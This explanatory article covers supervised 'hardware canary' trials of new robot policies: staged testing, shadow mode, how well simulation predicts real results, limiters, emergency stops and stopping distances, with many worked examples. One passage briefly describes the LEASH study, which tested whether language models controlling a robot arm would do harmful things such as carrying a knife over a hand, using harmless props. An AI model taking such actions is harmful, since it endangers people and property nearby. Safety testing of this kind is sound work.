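# Hardware canary tests for robot policies: small supervised trials at reduced speed and force

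## What is a hardware canary for a robot policy?

A hardware canary is a small trial of a new robot policy on a physical robot. A person watches every run, and engineers tightly limit the robot's speed, force, working space and number of attempts. They use the result to help decide whether to test the policy more widely. Suppose a robot arm in a canteen kitchen places cups on a tray, and its engineers have trained a new version of the software that controls it. They have the new version place ten cups before they let it place a thousand. The arm moves at a fraction of its normal speed, an operator keeps a hand on the stop button, and nobody else may come within the arm's reach.

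The policy is the learned or written program that turns the robot's sensor readings into motion commands. An attempt, also called a rollout, trial or episode in papers, is one run of the policy from a set starting state to success, failure or a stop. The candidate is the new version of the policy, and the incumbent is the version in use that it would replace. A limiter sits between the policy and the motors and clips or blocks any command that exceeds a set limit on speed, force, position or rate of change. Promotion is the decision to let the candidate move on to broader testing or into use.

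A candidate includes more than a trained network. In *EndoRSI* (2026), a project on policies for endoscopic robots, it consisted of the policy code, its saved weights, a manifest, the task instruction and the execution settings. All of these stayed fixed during a live trial, because if someone changes a setting between attempts three and four, the ten attempts no longer test the same candidate.

### The canary in software

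The name comes from coal miners, who carried a canary underground because toxic gas would kill the bird before it killed them. Software engineers borrowed the name for a cautious way of releasing new code. *Canary Release* (2014), an article on the programmer Martin Fowler's website, describes the method as slowly rolling out a new version to a small subset of users before everybody gets it. The practice is older than the name, and some teams call it a phased or incremental rollout.

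Google's *Canarying Releases*, a guide for engineers who run online services, defines canarying as deploying a change to part of a service for a limited time and evaluating how it performs. The engineers first send a small fraction of requests, say 5 per cent, to the new version (the canary), while the old version (the control) handles the rest. For a set period, they or an automatic monitor compare the two on a few measures that reflect problems for users, such as the share of failed requests and the response time. If the canary's results stay close to the control's, the engineers increase the fraction, often in stages, until the new version handles all requests. If the results are clearly worse, they return all traffic to the old version. In the notation of *ICAN-DEPLOY* (Qin, Boukhers and colleagues, 2026), a fraction *f* of traffic goes to the new version for a time *t*, after which *f*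 rises to 1 (promotion) or falls to 0 (rollback).

Google gives the example of a faulty release that fails 20 per cent of the requests it handles. If it receives only 5 per cent of the traffic, 1 per cent of all requests fail instead of 20 per cent, and only until someone rolls it back. But an overall error rate of 1 per cent can pass for ordinary noise, so the engineers have to plot the old and new versions separately.

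### What changes with a robot

A web service may have thousands of interchangeable servers, so it can divide requests between a canary and a control group running at the same time. A laboratory with only one arm can't do this, and its engineers end up comparing the candidate's attempts today with the incumbent's attempts last week. Google considers such before-and-after comparisons risky even for software, because time is one of the biggest sources of change in any measurement. On a robot, the gripper pads wear, someone nudges a camera, or the afternoon sun reaches the table. Alternating the two policies on the same arm, attempt by attempt, removes much of the problem but requires extra attempts with the incumbent.

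Rollback also achieves less for a robot than for software. A software team that reroutes its users has mostly restored the service. Engineers can reload the incumbent policy on an arm just as quickly, but that does not mend a bent gripper or a bruised hand. In *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) let GPT-6 Astra, a large language model from OpenAI, control robot arms directly. It ranked first among 43 controllers in simulation but succeeded in only 22 per cent of its 2,100 attempts, so trouble on real arms was no great surprise. There its actions damaged equipment, which loading a better policy afterwards would not have repaired. The team never completed the official hardware test, and of the 33 attempts they kept from around the safety stop, one was a full success.

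In Google's model, harm is proportional to the share of traffic that meets the fault, and each failed request is as bad for its user as it would be in a full release. A hardware canary has to reduce the harm from each failure as well as the number of attempts. Kinetic energy grows with the square of speed, so an arm at half speed carries a quarter of the energy into whatever it hits. A force cap limits how hard the gripper can press, and a workspace boundary keeps it away from the operator and the camera mounts. In *EndoRSI*, the software that ran the robot turned the policy's outputs into bounded motor commands, and a human operator controlled resets, early termination and the emergency stop, which halts the robot immediately, regardless of the policy's output.

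The name "canary" suits the purpose of the trial, which is to give early warning with little risk, better than it suits these milder conditions. A software canary serves real users on the live system. Google excludes tests with artificial traffic from its definition of canarying, and notes that such tests can miss faults that appear only in real use. Ten slow attempts with cups that an engineer has set out by hand are more like those excluded tests.

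### Where the canary comes in the order of tests

Most faults in a candidate policy should show up before the arm moves. *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026), a textbook on training policies by trial and error, gives a typical six-step path: offline evaluation, stress tests in a simulator, replay in a digital twin (a simulated copy of the particular system), shadow mode, a limited canary with guardrails, and full deployment once the team has tested its monitoring and rollback. For the cup-placing arm, it makes sense to add a broader testing stage between the canary and full deployment.

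| Stage | What happens with the cup-placing arm | Does the candidate move the real arm? |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluation | Engineers compare the candidate's commands with those in recorded demonstrations | No |
| Simulation | The candidate places simulated cups, awkward ones included | No |
| Replay | Logs from the real kitchen drive a simulated copy of it | No |
| Shadow mode | The incumbent places cups while software logs what the candidate would have commanded | No |
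| Supervised canary | The candidate makes ten slow attempts while an operator watches | Yes, under tight limits |
| Broader testing | The candidate makes hundreds or thousands of attempts, with more kinds of cup and wider limits | Yes |
| Deployment | The candidate replaces the incumbent | Yes |

*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, arranges evaluation in much the same order, from logged data through simulation to the real world, by how much interaction and physical evidence each setting provides. It treats the settings as different kinds of evidence, not interchangeable scores. The survey includes a comparison from a project called SIMPLER, which covered six saved policies for a Google robot and three categories of task. The offline measure, how closely a policy's commands matched the recorded ones, had an average correlation of only 0.31 with success on the real robot, while success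 in a simulator that imitated the look of the real scenes had an average correlation of 0.92. Six policies are a small sample for a correlation, but a good offline score is clearly a poor reason to skip the simulator.

Shadow mode is the last stage at which the candidate cannot damage anything. The incumbent drives the arm as usual. The candidate receives the same live camera images and joint readings, but the system logs its commands instead of sending them to the motors. Bista gives a short program that records both controllers' actions at each time step, estimates the risk of each with a separate safety model and stores the difference. In a worked example with a communication network and a drone, the candidate may enter the canary test only after its estimated risk has stayed below a threshold through 48 hours of replay.

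Shadow mode closely resembles "traffic teeing" in software engineering, where the new version receives a copy of the live requests and the system discards its responses. Google considers traffic teeing a weak test for systems that carry state from one request to the next. The same weakness applies to robots, because a robot's commands change the surroundings it must respond to next. If the candidate policy would have gripped a cup a centimetre lower, the next camera image still shows the incumbent's grip, so the log never contains the result of the candidate's command. Shadow mode can therefore expose a wildly wrong command, but it can't show whether the cup would have stayed in the gripper.

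It also requires an incumbent that does the same job, and a robot facing its first task has none. *DexDICE* (2026), a study of policies that learn from recorded data, used a shorter sequence. Its candidates had to steer a robot past obstacles to a goal, and they first ran in a simulator calibrated against logs from the real robot. Each method made 250 simulated attempts, and the version that passed then made ten on the real robot. The stated purpose of the simulated attempts was to avoid hardware damage. Qin and colleagues go from validation to shadow mode to canary to promotion or rollback. They merge two of the stages in the table, because a candidate leaves their shadow stage after a clean "shadow replay".

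### How settled the term is

"Hardware canary" is not an established term in robot standards. Qin and colleagues apply the word "canary" to robots, but they ran their 100 canary cycles on a simulated arm and left large-scale physical trials to later work. Bista also uses the word, with examples from communication networks and drones.

Work with real robots often describes the practice in other terms. *DexDICE* presents its ten attempts as part of an evaluation protocol, and *EndoRSI* describes its controls as a boundary of authority between the people and the coding agent that wrote the candidates. In *RouterVLA*, Ren, Yi and colleagues (2026) write that robot teams routinely "smoke test" candidate policies, an engineering term for a brief first run to see whether anything obvious breaks, though their own 34,752 recorded attempts come from a simulated benchmark. Kolhar (2026), a test engineer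 at the humanoid-robot company Figure AI, discusses several ISO safety standards and a range of test methods in the opinion article *We know how to build smarter robots*, but does not mention canaries. He argues more broadly that standards and testing have fallen behind robots that learn. Finding evidence about hardware canaries therefore requires searching under several names and checking whether each trial used a real robot.

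### The two jobs of a canary

The ten cup placements limit harm while nobody yet knows how the candidate behaves on the real arm, and they produce evidence for deciding what to do next. That decision can have more than two outcomes. *RoboLineage* (2026), a system for keeping records across successive robot policies, has four (deploy, hold, roll back, collect more data) and requires an operator to confirm any deployment or rollback.

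Writers on software disagree about how much evidence one trial should supply. *Canary Release* distinguishes canaries from A/B tests, which compare two versions to learn which does better. A canary should catch faults within minutes or hours, while an A/B test can need days to reach statistical significance. Google, however, calls canarying "effectively an A/B testing process". The disagreement matters little for a busy service. At a million requests a day, a 5 per cent canary receives 50,000, which is a large sample for either purpose and leaves 95 per cent of the traffic unexposed.

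Ten attempts on an arm may well reveal that the arm lunges at the tray. But a candidate that drops one cup in twenty has about a 60 per cent chance of placing all ten safely (0.95 to the tenth power, if the attempts are independent). A team that takes ten clean placements as proof of improvement risks a false promotion, the promotion of a candidate that is not better or not safe enough. Teams can be tempted to do this, and Ren and colleagues describe some that reduce their smoke tests to a single overall winner. Yu (2026), in *You Don't Need To Stay in The Loop*, designs the promotion rule of an automated training system around this error and measures how often it happens, but without any hardware experiment.

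Google eases the tension by running the canary in stages. The first stage is small and checks for obvious signs of failure, such as crashes and failed requests. Later stages expose more traffic and can use subtler measures. For the arm, testers would use the first ten attempts to look for collisions, limiter activations and emergency stops, then compare success rates in broader testing.

Staging does not remove the conflict between safety and testing the policy, because the same settings affect both. Low speed protects the gripper and the operator, but it can hide faults that appear only at full speed. Running fewer attempts reduces the chance of damage but gives a less precise estimate of how often the policy succeeds. If an operator presses stop as the arm drifts towards the edge of the tray, they may save a cup, but they will not find out whether the policy would have corrected itself.

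## What can a physical trial reveal that simulation and recorded data do not?

Some faults appear only when a policy's own commands move the hardware. *EndoRSI* documents one such case. A team at the Chinese University of Hong Kong used a coding agent (a language model that writes and runs software) to design policies for a motorised endoscope, a flexible tube with a camera at its tip. The robot had to push the tip through a round opening in a silicone model. The opening was 10 mm wide and the endoscope 6 mm thick, which left 2 mm on each side if the endoscope was centred. Each attempt began with the tip 5 cm from the opening, which was in the camera's view but off-centre.

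The team gave the agent 100 recordings of a medical endoscope steering towards a target in a pig's stomach and 100 of an industrial endoscope moving through a model colon, but none of the insertion task itself. The agent had to use these recordings to combine tracking and navigation into a policy for insertion.

### How the team divided control

The agent worked only between physical attempts. It analysed data, wrote candidate policies and studied the results of completed runs, but while the robot was armed it had no access to the live camera, the motors or the emergency stop. The investigators set the goal, authorised every run and recorded each outcome as a success, an ordinary failure or an emergency stop. They counted emergency stops as failures when calculating success rates.

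A separate program, the runtime, passed the policy's commands to the motors. The policy's network ran at its own pace and planned several commands ahead. Twenty times a second, the runtime took the newest valid command and applied fixed limits of 42 motor units (the robot's internal scale) for forward or backward motion and 120 for each of the two bending directions. The runtime also had a watchdog, a 150-millisecond timer that trips when a program stops responding. If the watchdog tripped or no valid command was available, the runtime sent zero to the motors. The operator could also press the emergency stop.

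These protections handle a frozen program, an oversized command and anything the operator notices in time, but they let through a wrong command that arrives on time and is moderate in size.

The first insertion trial in *EndoRSI* comes close to a hardware canary, since the team used the result to decide what to do next. However, *EndoRSI* does not call its trials canaries or report a phase at reduced speed followed by one at full speed.

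### The "align, then advance" policy

The investigators suggested steering until the opening was centred, then pushing. The agent checked both steps against the recordings. In 10,284 frames of tracking data, the target's offset from the centre of the image accounted for 34 per cent of the variation in one bending command and 37 per cent in the other. The offset was therefore useful for predicting the commands, but most of the variation remained unexplained. In 13,810 frames of navigation data, the endoscope moved forward mostly when it was nearly straight. The average forward command was 16.7 motor units in the quarter of frames with the least bending, and below 0.6 in each of the other three quarters.

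The agent also used the recordings to test a plausible rule, that the endoscope bends towards the dark centre of the passage. It dropped the rule because they showed almost no such relation, so the offline analysis was clearly worth doing.

The resulting policy, ZS-A, used the tracking skill to control bending and a simple gate to control forward motion. The gate opened after four consecutive predictions of low bending and sent a forward command of 16.7 units. The agent replayed recorded frames through the gate, which opened more often when the target was near the centre than when it was far off, as intended.

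On the robot, ZS-A succeeded in 0 of 16 attempts, and the operator pressed the emergency stop in all 16. In every attempt the forward command jumped by at least 10 units in a single 50-millisecond step. The first lunge came at a median of 0.15 seconds, which left the tip barely any time to steer. If the policy made one prediction per step, the fourth prediction came 0.15 seconds after the first, so in at least half of the attempts the gate opened about as early as it could. The team ended the trial after the sixteenth stop, for safety.

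The recordings had supported the rule because they came from a model colon, where a straight endoscope usually had a clear passage ahead and pushing was the right thing to do. In front of a silicone wall with a small hole, the tracking skill could call for little bending while the hole was still off to one side. The recordings also contained no examples of what to do when the tip met the edge of an opening, so ZS-A had not learned to stop there. In the team's published example trace, the forward command stayed on until the operator intervened.

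The trial also revealed a gap in the safety limits. The runtime passed on a forward command of 16.7 units because it was well below the limit of 42, but the sudden jump to that value was dangerous. For later policies, the team added a limit on the rate of change, so the forward command could rise by no more than 2 units per step. With this limit, a policy needs nine steps, a little under half a second, to reach 16.7.

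The agent had also prepared a policy that switched between the two skills in stages. After this result, the team dropped that policy without running it on the robot, because it had the same weakness.

### Four later generations

The team turned to a vision-language-action (VLA) policy, a single network that converts camera images and a written instruction directly into motion commands. The agent trained the first generation on the tracking and navigation recordings, with added examples of when to stop. Each later generation also learned from the previous generation's physical attempts.

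| Policy | Successes | Emergency stops | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZS-A | 0 of 16 | 16 | First insertion policy |
| Gen1 | 2 of 21 | 5 | New network, stop examples, limit on the rate of change |
| Gen2 | 8 of 21 | 0 | Training on Gen1's two successes; new instruction; new motor scaling and smoothing |
| Gen3 | 14 of 21 | 0 | Training on Gen2's failures as well as its successes; new instruction |
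| Gen4 | 17 of 21 | 0 | Training on Gen3's failures and successes; new instruction |

To learn from a failed attempt, the agent set the target forward motion to zero for the last 35 per cent of the attempt and wherever the tip had moved forward while strongly bent. It kept the recorded steering as the target, so the network received examples of where not to push but no steering corrections.

A comparison line of policies that learned only from its own successes succeeded 1, 3, 3 and 3 times in four rounds of 21 attempts. *EndoRSI* cautions against attributing the difference between this line and the other to learning from failures. The two lines also learned from different sets of successful attempts and had different starting networks, instructions and motor settings. In addition, the generations ran one after another, not in random order. Between Gen1 and Gen2, the team changed the scaling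 of the bending commands, raised the forward gain from 1 to 1.3, smoothed the commands and rewrote the instruction to specify short, guarded steps. Any of these changes could have helped reduce emergency stops from five to zero.

A later experiment on pig windpipes isolated one of these factors, the motor settings. When the team gave the final comparison policy Gen4's settings, its successes rose from 4 to 7 out of 21, while Gen4 had 16. Most of the gap remained. Two people who steered the endoscope by hand, one of them a novice, each succeeded in all 21 attempts, so Gen4 also had room to improve.

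The evidence that each individual step helped is also statistically weak. The team used Fisher's exact test, which gives the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one if two policies were equally good. That probability was 0.07 for Gen2 against Gen1, 0.12 for Gen3 against Gen2 and 0.48 for Gen4 against Gen3. For Gen4 against Gen1, it was about 6 in a million. The changes together very probably helped, but 21 attempts per policy are too few to show which steps were responsible.

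### Why good predictions can make a bad policy

Imitation learning trains a policy to predict what a demonstrator did in each recorded situation. The usual offline test measures how well the policy predicts this on demonstrations kept out of training. Both average the error over situations that the demonstrator's actions led to, whereas on a robot the policy's own actions affect which situations come next.

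Suppose the arm that places cups drifts 5 mm to the left of every demonstrated path. The network has no example of how to recover from there, so its next command may well be worse, and the arm may drift further. Small errors can compound until the arm reaches a position unlike anything in the data. Testing on more held-out demonstrations does not reveal this problem, because the demonstrator never drifted either.

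A policy can also predict a demonstrator's actions well without responding to the camera at all. *EndoRSI* showed this with a predictor that ignored the image and, at every step, repeated the demonstrator's true previous action. Its error was lower than that of the policies that used the camera, because motion commands usually change little from one moment to the next. It could not have controlled a robot, because no demonstrator would be there to supply the previous action. If it had started from a standstill and received its own outputs instead, it would have predicted zero at every step.

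*Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning* (2021) gives a calculation for this "copycat" problem. If copying the previous action is exactly right except when the demonstrator changes action, and each miss counts as an error of 1, the average error equals the fraction of steps at which the action changes. A copycat therefore has an error of 0.02 if the demonstrator changes action once in 50 steps, and ordinary training will favour it over a policy that uses the camera but is off by 0.05 on average. Yet the few moments of change are often the ones that matter, such as closing the gripper or stopping at the edge of the tray. *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction* (2022) uses the example of a self-driving car that meets a pedestrian. The expert brakes at once, while the copycat repeats its last action and brakes late or not at all.

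Offline error can badly mislead a team. In *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, Cowling (2026) trained four kinds of policy to pick up a green ball with a low-cost arm and drop it in a basket, and compared their errors on 25 held-out demonstrations with their results in 930 attempts on the real arm. The policy with the lowest error, a version of the Diffusion Policy method, succeeded in 3 of 110 attempts. In 96 per cent of its attempts, the arm never left its resting position.

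This failure cannot appear in a set of demonstrations, because the demonstrator always started moving eventually. The recordings began with a short idle period in which the correct prediction was to stay still, so a policy that never starts does well on those frames. When Cowling cut the idle periods from the training data, success rose from 2 in 40 attempts to 34 in 70, although the offline error looked slightly worse. Lighting also contributed, since the laboratory was dimmer during the tests than during the recordings. In brighter light, the policy that rarely moved started in 16 of 50 attempts instead of 2.

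Cowling's results also give good support for using offline error. Two of his policies, SmolVLA and π0.5, had almost equal errors over the same prediction length. SmolVLA succeeded in 38 per cent of all attempts and π0.5 in 73 per cent, but among attempts in which the arm moved, the rates were 71 and 73 per cent. Offline error was informative about how well the arm did the task once it had started, and it also helped in deciding when to stop training. He tested one task in one laboratory, and some of his other comparisons are uneven because the policies predicted different numbers of steps ahead. Even so, the first physical attempt would probably have revealed a fault that ends 96 per cent of attempts.

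### How well does simulation predict results on hardware?

A simulator avoids the main weakness of recorded data because the candidate's commands move a simulated arm and the next simulated image shows the result. Errors can therefore compound as they would in reality. The simulator's weakness is its physics. As *Physical AI* notes, an image can show an object's shape while leaving its mass, friction and state of contact uncertain, so whoever builds the simulator has to estimate them.

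With enough care, simulated and real results can agree well. *SO-101 Bench* (Hickok, 2026) tested five policies on a low-cost robot arm and in a digital twin of the arm and its surroundings. None of the five had trained on real data from Hickok's set-up. The policies ranked in the same order in the twin and on the arm, even though the real tests took place in a new room with some unfamiliar objects. The real samples were small, so the order is less certain than the perfect match suggests. One policy beat another on the arm by 29 successes to 24, out of 45 attempts each, and a repeat could easily have reversed that.

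*DREAM* (2026) reports similar agreement for three types of policy on two tasks, putting blocks into a bowl and packing fruit. Simulation can also show how a single policy's performance changes during training. In *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (2025), a policy for packing soft toys was at its best after 5,000 training iterations and much worse after 7,000, both in simulation and on the robot. A team could have used the simulator to choose which version to try on hardware and avoided some failed attempts.

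Simulation predicts success rates less accurately than it predicts how policies rank. Hickok's twin overestimated the success rate of every policy, by 9 to 31 percentage points, while the simulator in *DREAM* mostly underestimated success rates, by 7 to 14 points. A team therefore can't apply a standard correction to a simulated score. If a new policy succeeds in 80 per cent of simulated attempts, only attempts on the real arm can show whether the real rate is closer to 50 or 90 per cent.

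Agreement in one laboratory also does not guarantee agreement in another. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compared three existing simulators with the same real robot set-up, using five policies, nine tabletop tasks, 11,800 simulated attempts and 1,115 real ones. The experimenters varied the scene's appearance and layout, the objects and the wording of the instruction. For each kind of change, they calculated a rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other.

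| Simulator | Look of the scene | Layout | Wording | New objects | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIMPLER | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.20 | not tested | 0.40 |
| VLA-Arena | 0.00 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| REALM | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

SIMPLER's results were much better in its own comparison, which used other policies and a different robot. The correlation between VLA-Arena's ranking of the policies and the real ranking was 1 when the wording changed, but 0 when the lighting and image quality changed. These correlations are rough, because each rests on only five policies, and the real ranking on five attempts per policy, task and kind of change. Still, such a wide spread within a single simulator is a strong reason not to trust it outside the conditions in which someone has checked it.

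The experimenters found better agreement between simulation and reality when the policies failed for the same reasons in both. On the real robot, unfamiliar objects caused the most trouble, followed by layout changes. REALM reproduced that order. In VLA-Arena, layout changes were the hardest, and its rankings were less reliable. Briefly training the policies on data from REALM raised its average correlation from 0.70 to 0.88, and ten demonstrations per task worked best. With twenty, the simulator matched the policies' real weaknesses less well than it had with no extra training, probably because the policies had become too specialised in the simulated tasks. The extra training also changes the network, so a team preparing a hardware canary would have a simulated score for a policy that is no longer quite the candidate it started with.

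How well simulation predicts real results also depends on the type of task. *H2RBench* (2026) found that simulation largely preserved the real ranking of different training methods for insertion and for tasks with several steps, but preserved it less well for stacking. A stack depends on precise alignment and stable contact, so small errors in a simulated object's shape or friction can decide whether the stack stands. The insertion result shows that simulation can still rank methods fairly well on some tasks where parts touch.

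*PRM-as-a-Judge 1.5* (2026) reports both real and simulated results for nine policies on the RoboDojo benchmark. The rank correlation between their real and simulated success rates is about 0.58. InternVLA-A1, for example, came second on real robots but tied for seventh in simulation. However, the real and simulated parts of the benchmark emphasize different abilities, and eight of the nine policies succeeded in fewer than 5 per cent of their real attempts, so a few successes determined most of the real ranking.

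All these studies compare success rates, so they help a team judge which policy is likely to do the task more often. Before arming a robot, an operator also needs to know how a policy behaves when it fails. Two policies can both succeed in 10 per cent of attempts, even if one fails by stopping short of the opening and the other by driving into the wall.

*EndoRSI* does not report a simulated insertion trial, so it is unknown whether a simulator would have shown ZS-A's lunge. Even a crude model of the scene might have shown it, because the jump was in the command itself and typically came when the tip was still about 5 cm from the silicone. The force of the tip against the edge of the opening would have been much harder to simulate, since it depends on how the silicone deforms and how the tube buckles.

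## How is the trial set up, and who or what can stop it?

Before the first physical attempt, nobody knows exactly how the candidate policy will fail, so the team has to prepare for unexpected faults. For the cup-placing arm, a sensible order is to freeze the policy, check the interface and units with the motors off, clear and mark the space, and choose the starting states. The team then defines success, failure and emergency stop, names the person who authorises motion, and tests the stop. Most of these steps take minutes, and skipping one can waste an attempt or break something.

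### Checks with the motors off

Engineers freeze a candidate by recording the exact code, network weights and settings they will test, so that someone else could rebuild it later. *Nautilus* (Jin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes tools that help a coding agent connect policies, simulators and robots, and that write a receipt for every run. The receipt lists the source code version, the identifier of the container image (a packaged copy of the software and its dependencies), the test protocol, the main decisions and instructions for repeating the run. A file name such as "cup policy, final" doesn't reliably identify the candidate, because someone can overwrite the file between attempts. The settings of the limiter and any automatic monitor belong in the same record.

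The policy and the robot exchange data through an interface. In *Nautilus*, every robot must provide the same four functions: reset, read the sensors, apply an action and stop safely. Before a run, the software compares a written specification of the policy's inputs and outputs with the specification of the system it will control. This check catches a missing camera image or a command with the wrong number of values.

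But two specifications can match in form while the numbers mean different things. If the policy gives joint angles in degrees and the motor controller reads them as radians, the command still has the right number of values, but a turn of 1 degree becomes a turn of 57 degrees. A similar fault occurs if the policy outputs a change in position and the controller treats it as an absolute position. An engineer can check for these faults with the motors off by putting a cup 20 cm to the left of the gripper, running the policy on the live image, and reading the command, which should be a small step to the left. If the arm's joints turn freely without power, the engineer can also move it by hand and check that the readings change in the right direction and by the right amount.

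Passing these checks is not evidence that a policy can do its task. Jin and colleagues connected π0.5, a publicly released VLA policy, to a real Franka arm without changing the policy's code, but the policy could not do the task in their laboratory without further training.

Engineers also need to make sure no other program is commanding the motors. *Real Robot Deployment Setup*, a guide to running a jumping policy on the Unitree Go1, a small four-legged robot, warns that the manufacturer's controller starts when the robot powers up. Users first disable it and check that the robot stays in damping mode, in which the motors resist movement but do not hold the body up. They then run a short script that moves the body up and down along a pre-set path. The first powered movement is therefore predictable, and if it looks wrong, they know the learned policy is not the cause.

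### The space, the starting states and the definitions

The team removes everything within the arm's reach that is not needed for the task, and marks a line on the floor that people must stay behind. The line should be far enough beyond the arm's full reach to allow for anything it might drop or throw.

Harmless copies can replace dangerous objects. *LEASH* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether large language models controlling a robot arm would do harmful things, such as put a phone into water or carry a knife over someone's hand. The tests used silicone knives, empty phone cases, an electric candle, imitation milk and a half-body mannequin. The canteen arm could use plastic cups of cold water for its first ten attempts, before moving on to real crockery and hot coffee.

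If the operator picks each cup position after seeing the previous attempt, they may unintentionally drift towards positions that work. A list written in advance prevents this. For the simulated kitchen tests in *ENPIRE*, Xiao, Xie and colleagues (2026) generated 40 combinations of random seed, kitchen layout and visual style once, saved them in a file and used the same file for every method they compared. For shorter tests, they used part of that list instead of drawing a new one. On a real table, numbered tape marks and a shuffled order can fix the positions in advance.

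The starting state also determines which part of the task a trial covers. In many of *LEASH*'s physical runs, an operator placed the object in the gripper beforehand, because the team was studying safety and not grasping. If the canteen arm starts each attempt with a cup in its gripper, ten successes provide no evidence that it can pick one up.

Zhu and colleagues sort runs into harm, safe success and safe but incomplete. Any harm takes precedence, so a run in which the arm strikes the table and then delivers the cup counts as harm. A near miss also counts as harm, such as a cup of milk passing over a power strip without spilling, because judging how close each run came to damage would be subjective. Their harm rates are therefore higher than the rate of actual damage, which makes them less useful for predicting repair bills but suits a trial meant to give early warning.

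For the canteen arm, success could mean that the cup is upright on the tray within 30 seconds and the arm has touched nothing else. A dropped cup or a timeout would be an ordinary failure. Any press of the stop button would count as an emergency stop, even if the operator later decides it was unnecessary. Otherwise, a team that hopes to promote its candidate can explain away the attempts that frightened the operator.

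### Authorising motion and testing the stop

One named person should authorise each attempt after checking that everyone is behind the line. In *EndoRSI*, the investigators did this for every run. The Go1 guide's software includes a similar step. Its script checks for a wireless game controller, which serves as the emergency stop, and exits if it finds none. It then makes the controller vibrate and exits unless the operator presses the left stick within ten seconds. Once the operator presses it, the robot stands up and makes at most ten jumps. The operator can end the run at any point by pressing two shoulder buttons together.

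The ten-second check confirms that someone is holding a connected controller, but it doesn't test the stop, because the operator responds with a different button from the two that stop the robot. A fuller test would run a predictable movement, such as the up-and-down one, with the same stop connected. The operator would press the stop and check that the robot went slack before anyone loaded the learned policy.

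The controller is also a consumer device on a Bluetooth link. The guide recommends a separate adaptor because the computer's own Bluetooth chip worked badly with the controller. A stop like this is worth having, but it is not safety-rated, meaning it was not built and assessed to a functional-safety standard. If the radio link fails or the program that reads the buttons freezes, pressing them may do nothing. A wired button that cuts power to the motors does not depend on the radio link or the program.

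When the team tests the stop, it can also measure how far the arm moves after the press by running the arm at the speed planned for the trial and filming it beside a ruler.

### How far does the robot travel before it halts?

The total distance has two parts:

distance before halt = speed × reaction time + braking distance

The reaction time runs from when the danger becomes visible to when the robot starts to brake. It includes noticing, deciding, pressing the button and any delay in the electronics. Half a second is a reasonable assumption for an alert operator with a hand on the button. The braking distance is the square of the speed divided by twice the deceleration. The figures below assume a deceleration of 2 metres per second squared, which a team would replace with its own measurement.

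| Speed | Distance during a 0.5 s reaction | Braking distance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 m/s | 12.5 cm | 1.6 cm | about 14 cm |
| 1 m/s | 50 cm | 25 cm | 75 cm |

At four times the speed, the robot travels four times as far while the operator reacts and sixteen times as far while braking. If the operator has watched an hour of uneventful placements and takes a full second to react, the total stopping distance rises to about 27 cm at the slower speed and 1.25 m at the faster one. Even in the best case, an operator can stop an arm moving at 0.25 m/s before it hits a camera mount 30 cm from the gripper, but not one 10 cm away.

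In Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025), a person stopped a robot by hand. Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, asked eight of its researchers, none of them robotics experts, to program robot dogs to fetch beach balls. They worked in two teams, and only one could use Claude. That team told its robot to walk forward at 1 m/s for five seconds, but the other team's table was less than five metres away. Anthropic attributes the mistake to human arithmetic. The robot headed for the people at the table, and the event's organiser grabbed it and switched it off before it hurt anyone or damaged anything.

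Anthropic does not give the exact distance to the table. If it was four metres, and the robot braked as in the example above, the organiser had about 3.25 seconds to realise that something was wrong, which is enough for an alert person standing nearby. If the table had been one metre away, the organiser would have had a quarter of a second.

A speed cap of 0.25 m/s would have limited the same five-second command to 1.25 metres of travel, which would probably have made the team's arithmetic mistake harmless. A boundary in front of the table would also have worked, as would code that multiplied speed by duration and compared the result with the clear distance ahead. All three safeguards work equally well when the bad command comes from a learned policy.

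A person can therefore catch visible hazards that take a second or more to develop, such as an arm drifting towards the edge of the tray or a colleague stepping over the line. Faults that cause damage within the reaction time need an automatic limit. The "align, then advance" policy in *EndoRSI* first lunged after a median of 0.15 seconds, less than a third of the assumed reaction time, so the operator could only cut the lunge short. Force also needs an automatic limit, because a gripper can crush a cup without appearing to move.

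Automatic limits act on quantities such as speed, force and position, so they let through a slow, gentle movement that carries coffee over a laptop, which a person would stop at once.

### The layers that can stop an attempt

Because each kind of protection misses something, a trial should have several.

| Layer | What makes the robot stop | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Enabling device | The operator lets go of a hand-held switch or squeezes it hard | Dangers that the operator does not notice |
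| Emergency stop | A person or an automatic monitor triggers an immediate halt | Harm that happens within the reaction time |
| Watchdog | No valid signal arrives within a set time | Wrong commands that arrive on time |
| Workspace boundary | The robot reaches the edge of a permitted region | Harmful movements inside the region |
| Learned monitor | A trained model estimates that a failure is likely | Failures unlike those in its training |

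An enabling device is a switch with three positions, and the robot can move only while the operator holds it in the middle one. Startled people may let go or clench their hand, and either response stops the robot. Because the operator has to keep holding the switch, the robot also stops if they put it down to answer a question. This is the main advantage over an emergency stop, which works only when someone presses it.

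No single failure should disable all of these layers. If the policy, the watchdog and the boundary check run in one program, a crash can disable all three. This is a good reason to run the watchdog separately from the policy, as *EndoRSI* did, and to wire the hand-held devices directly to the circuit that powers the motors.

The team also has to know what state the robot will be in after a stop. An arm with brakes on its joints stays in position, still holding the cup. The Go1 sinks to the floor in damping mode, and a humanoid without overhead support falls over. A humanoid halfway through a flip cannot halt, so its automatic monitor has to select a way to end the movement.

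### Monitors that predict failure

Runtime failure detectors monitor a policy as it runs and raise an alarm when an attempt appears to be failing. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026), a Stanford dissertation, combines two such detectors in a system called Sentinel. One checks whether the policy's successive predictions are consistent. Many policies predict a short sequence of actions, carry out part of it and then predict again, so successive predictions overlap. If the overlapping parts disagree strongly, the policy is probably behaving erratically. The other uses a vision-language model, which interprets images and text together, to check whether the task is still progressing.

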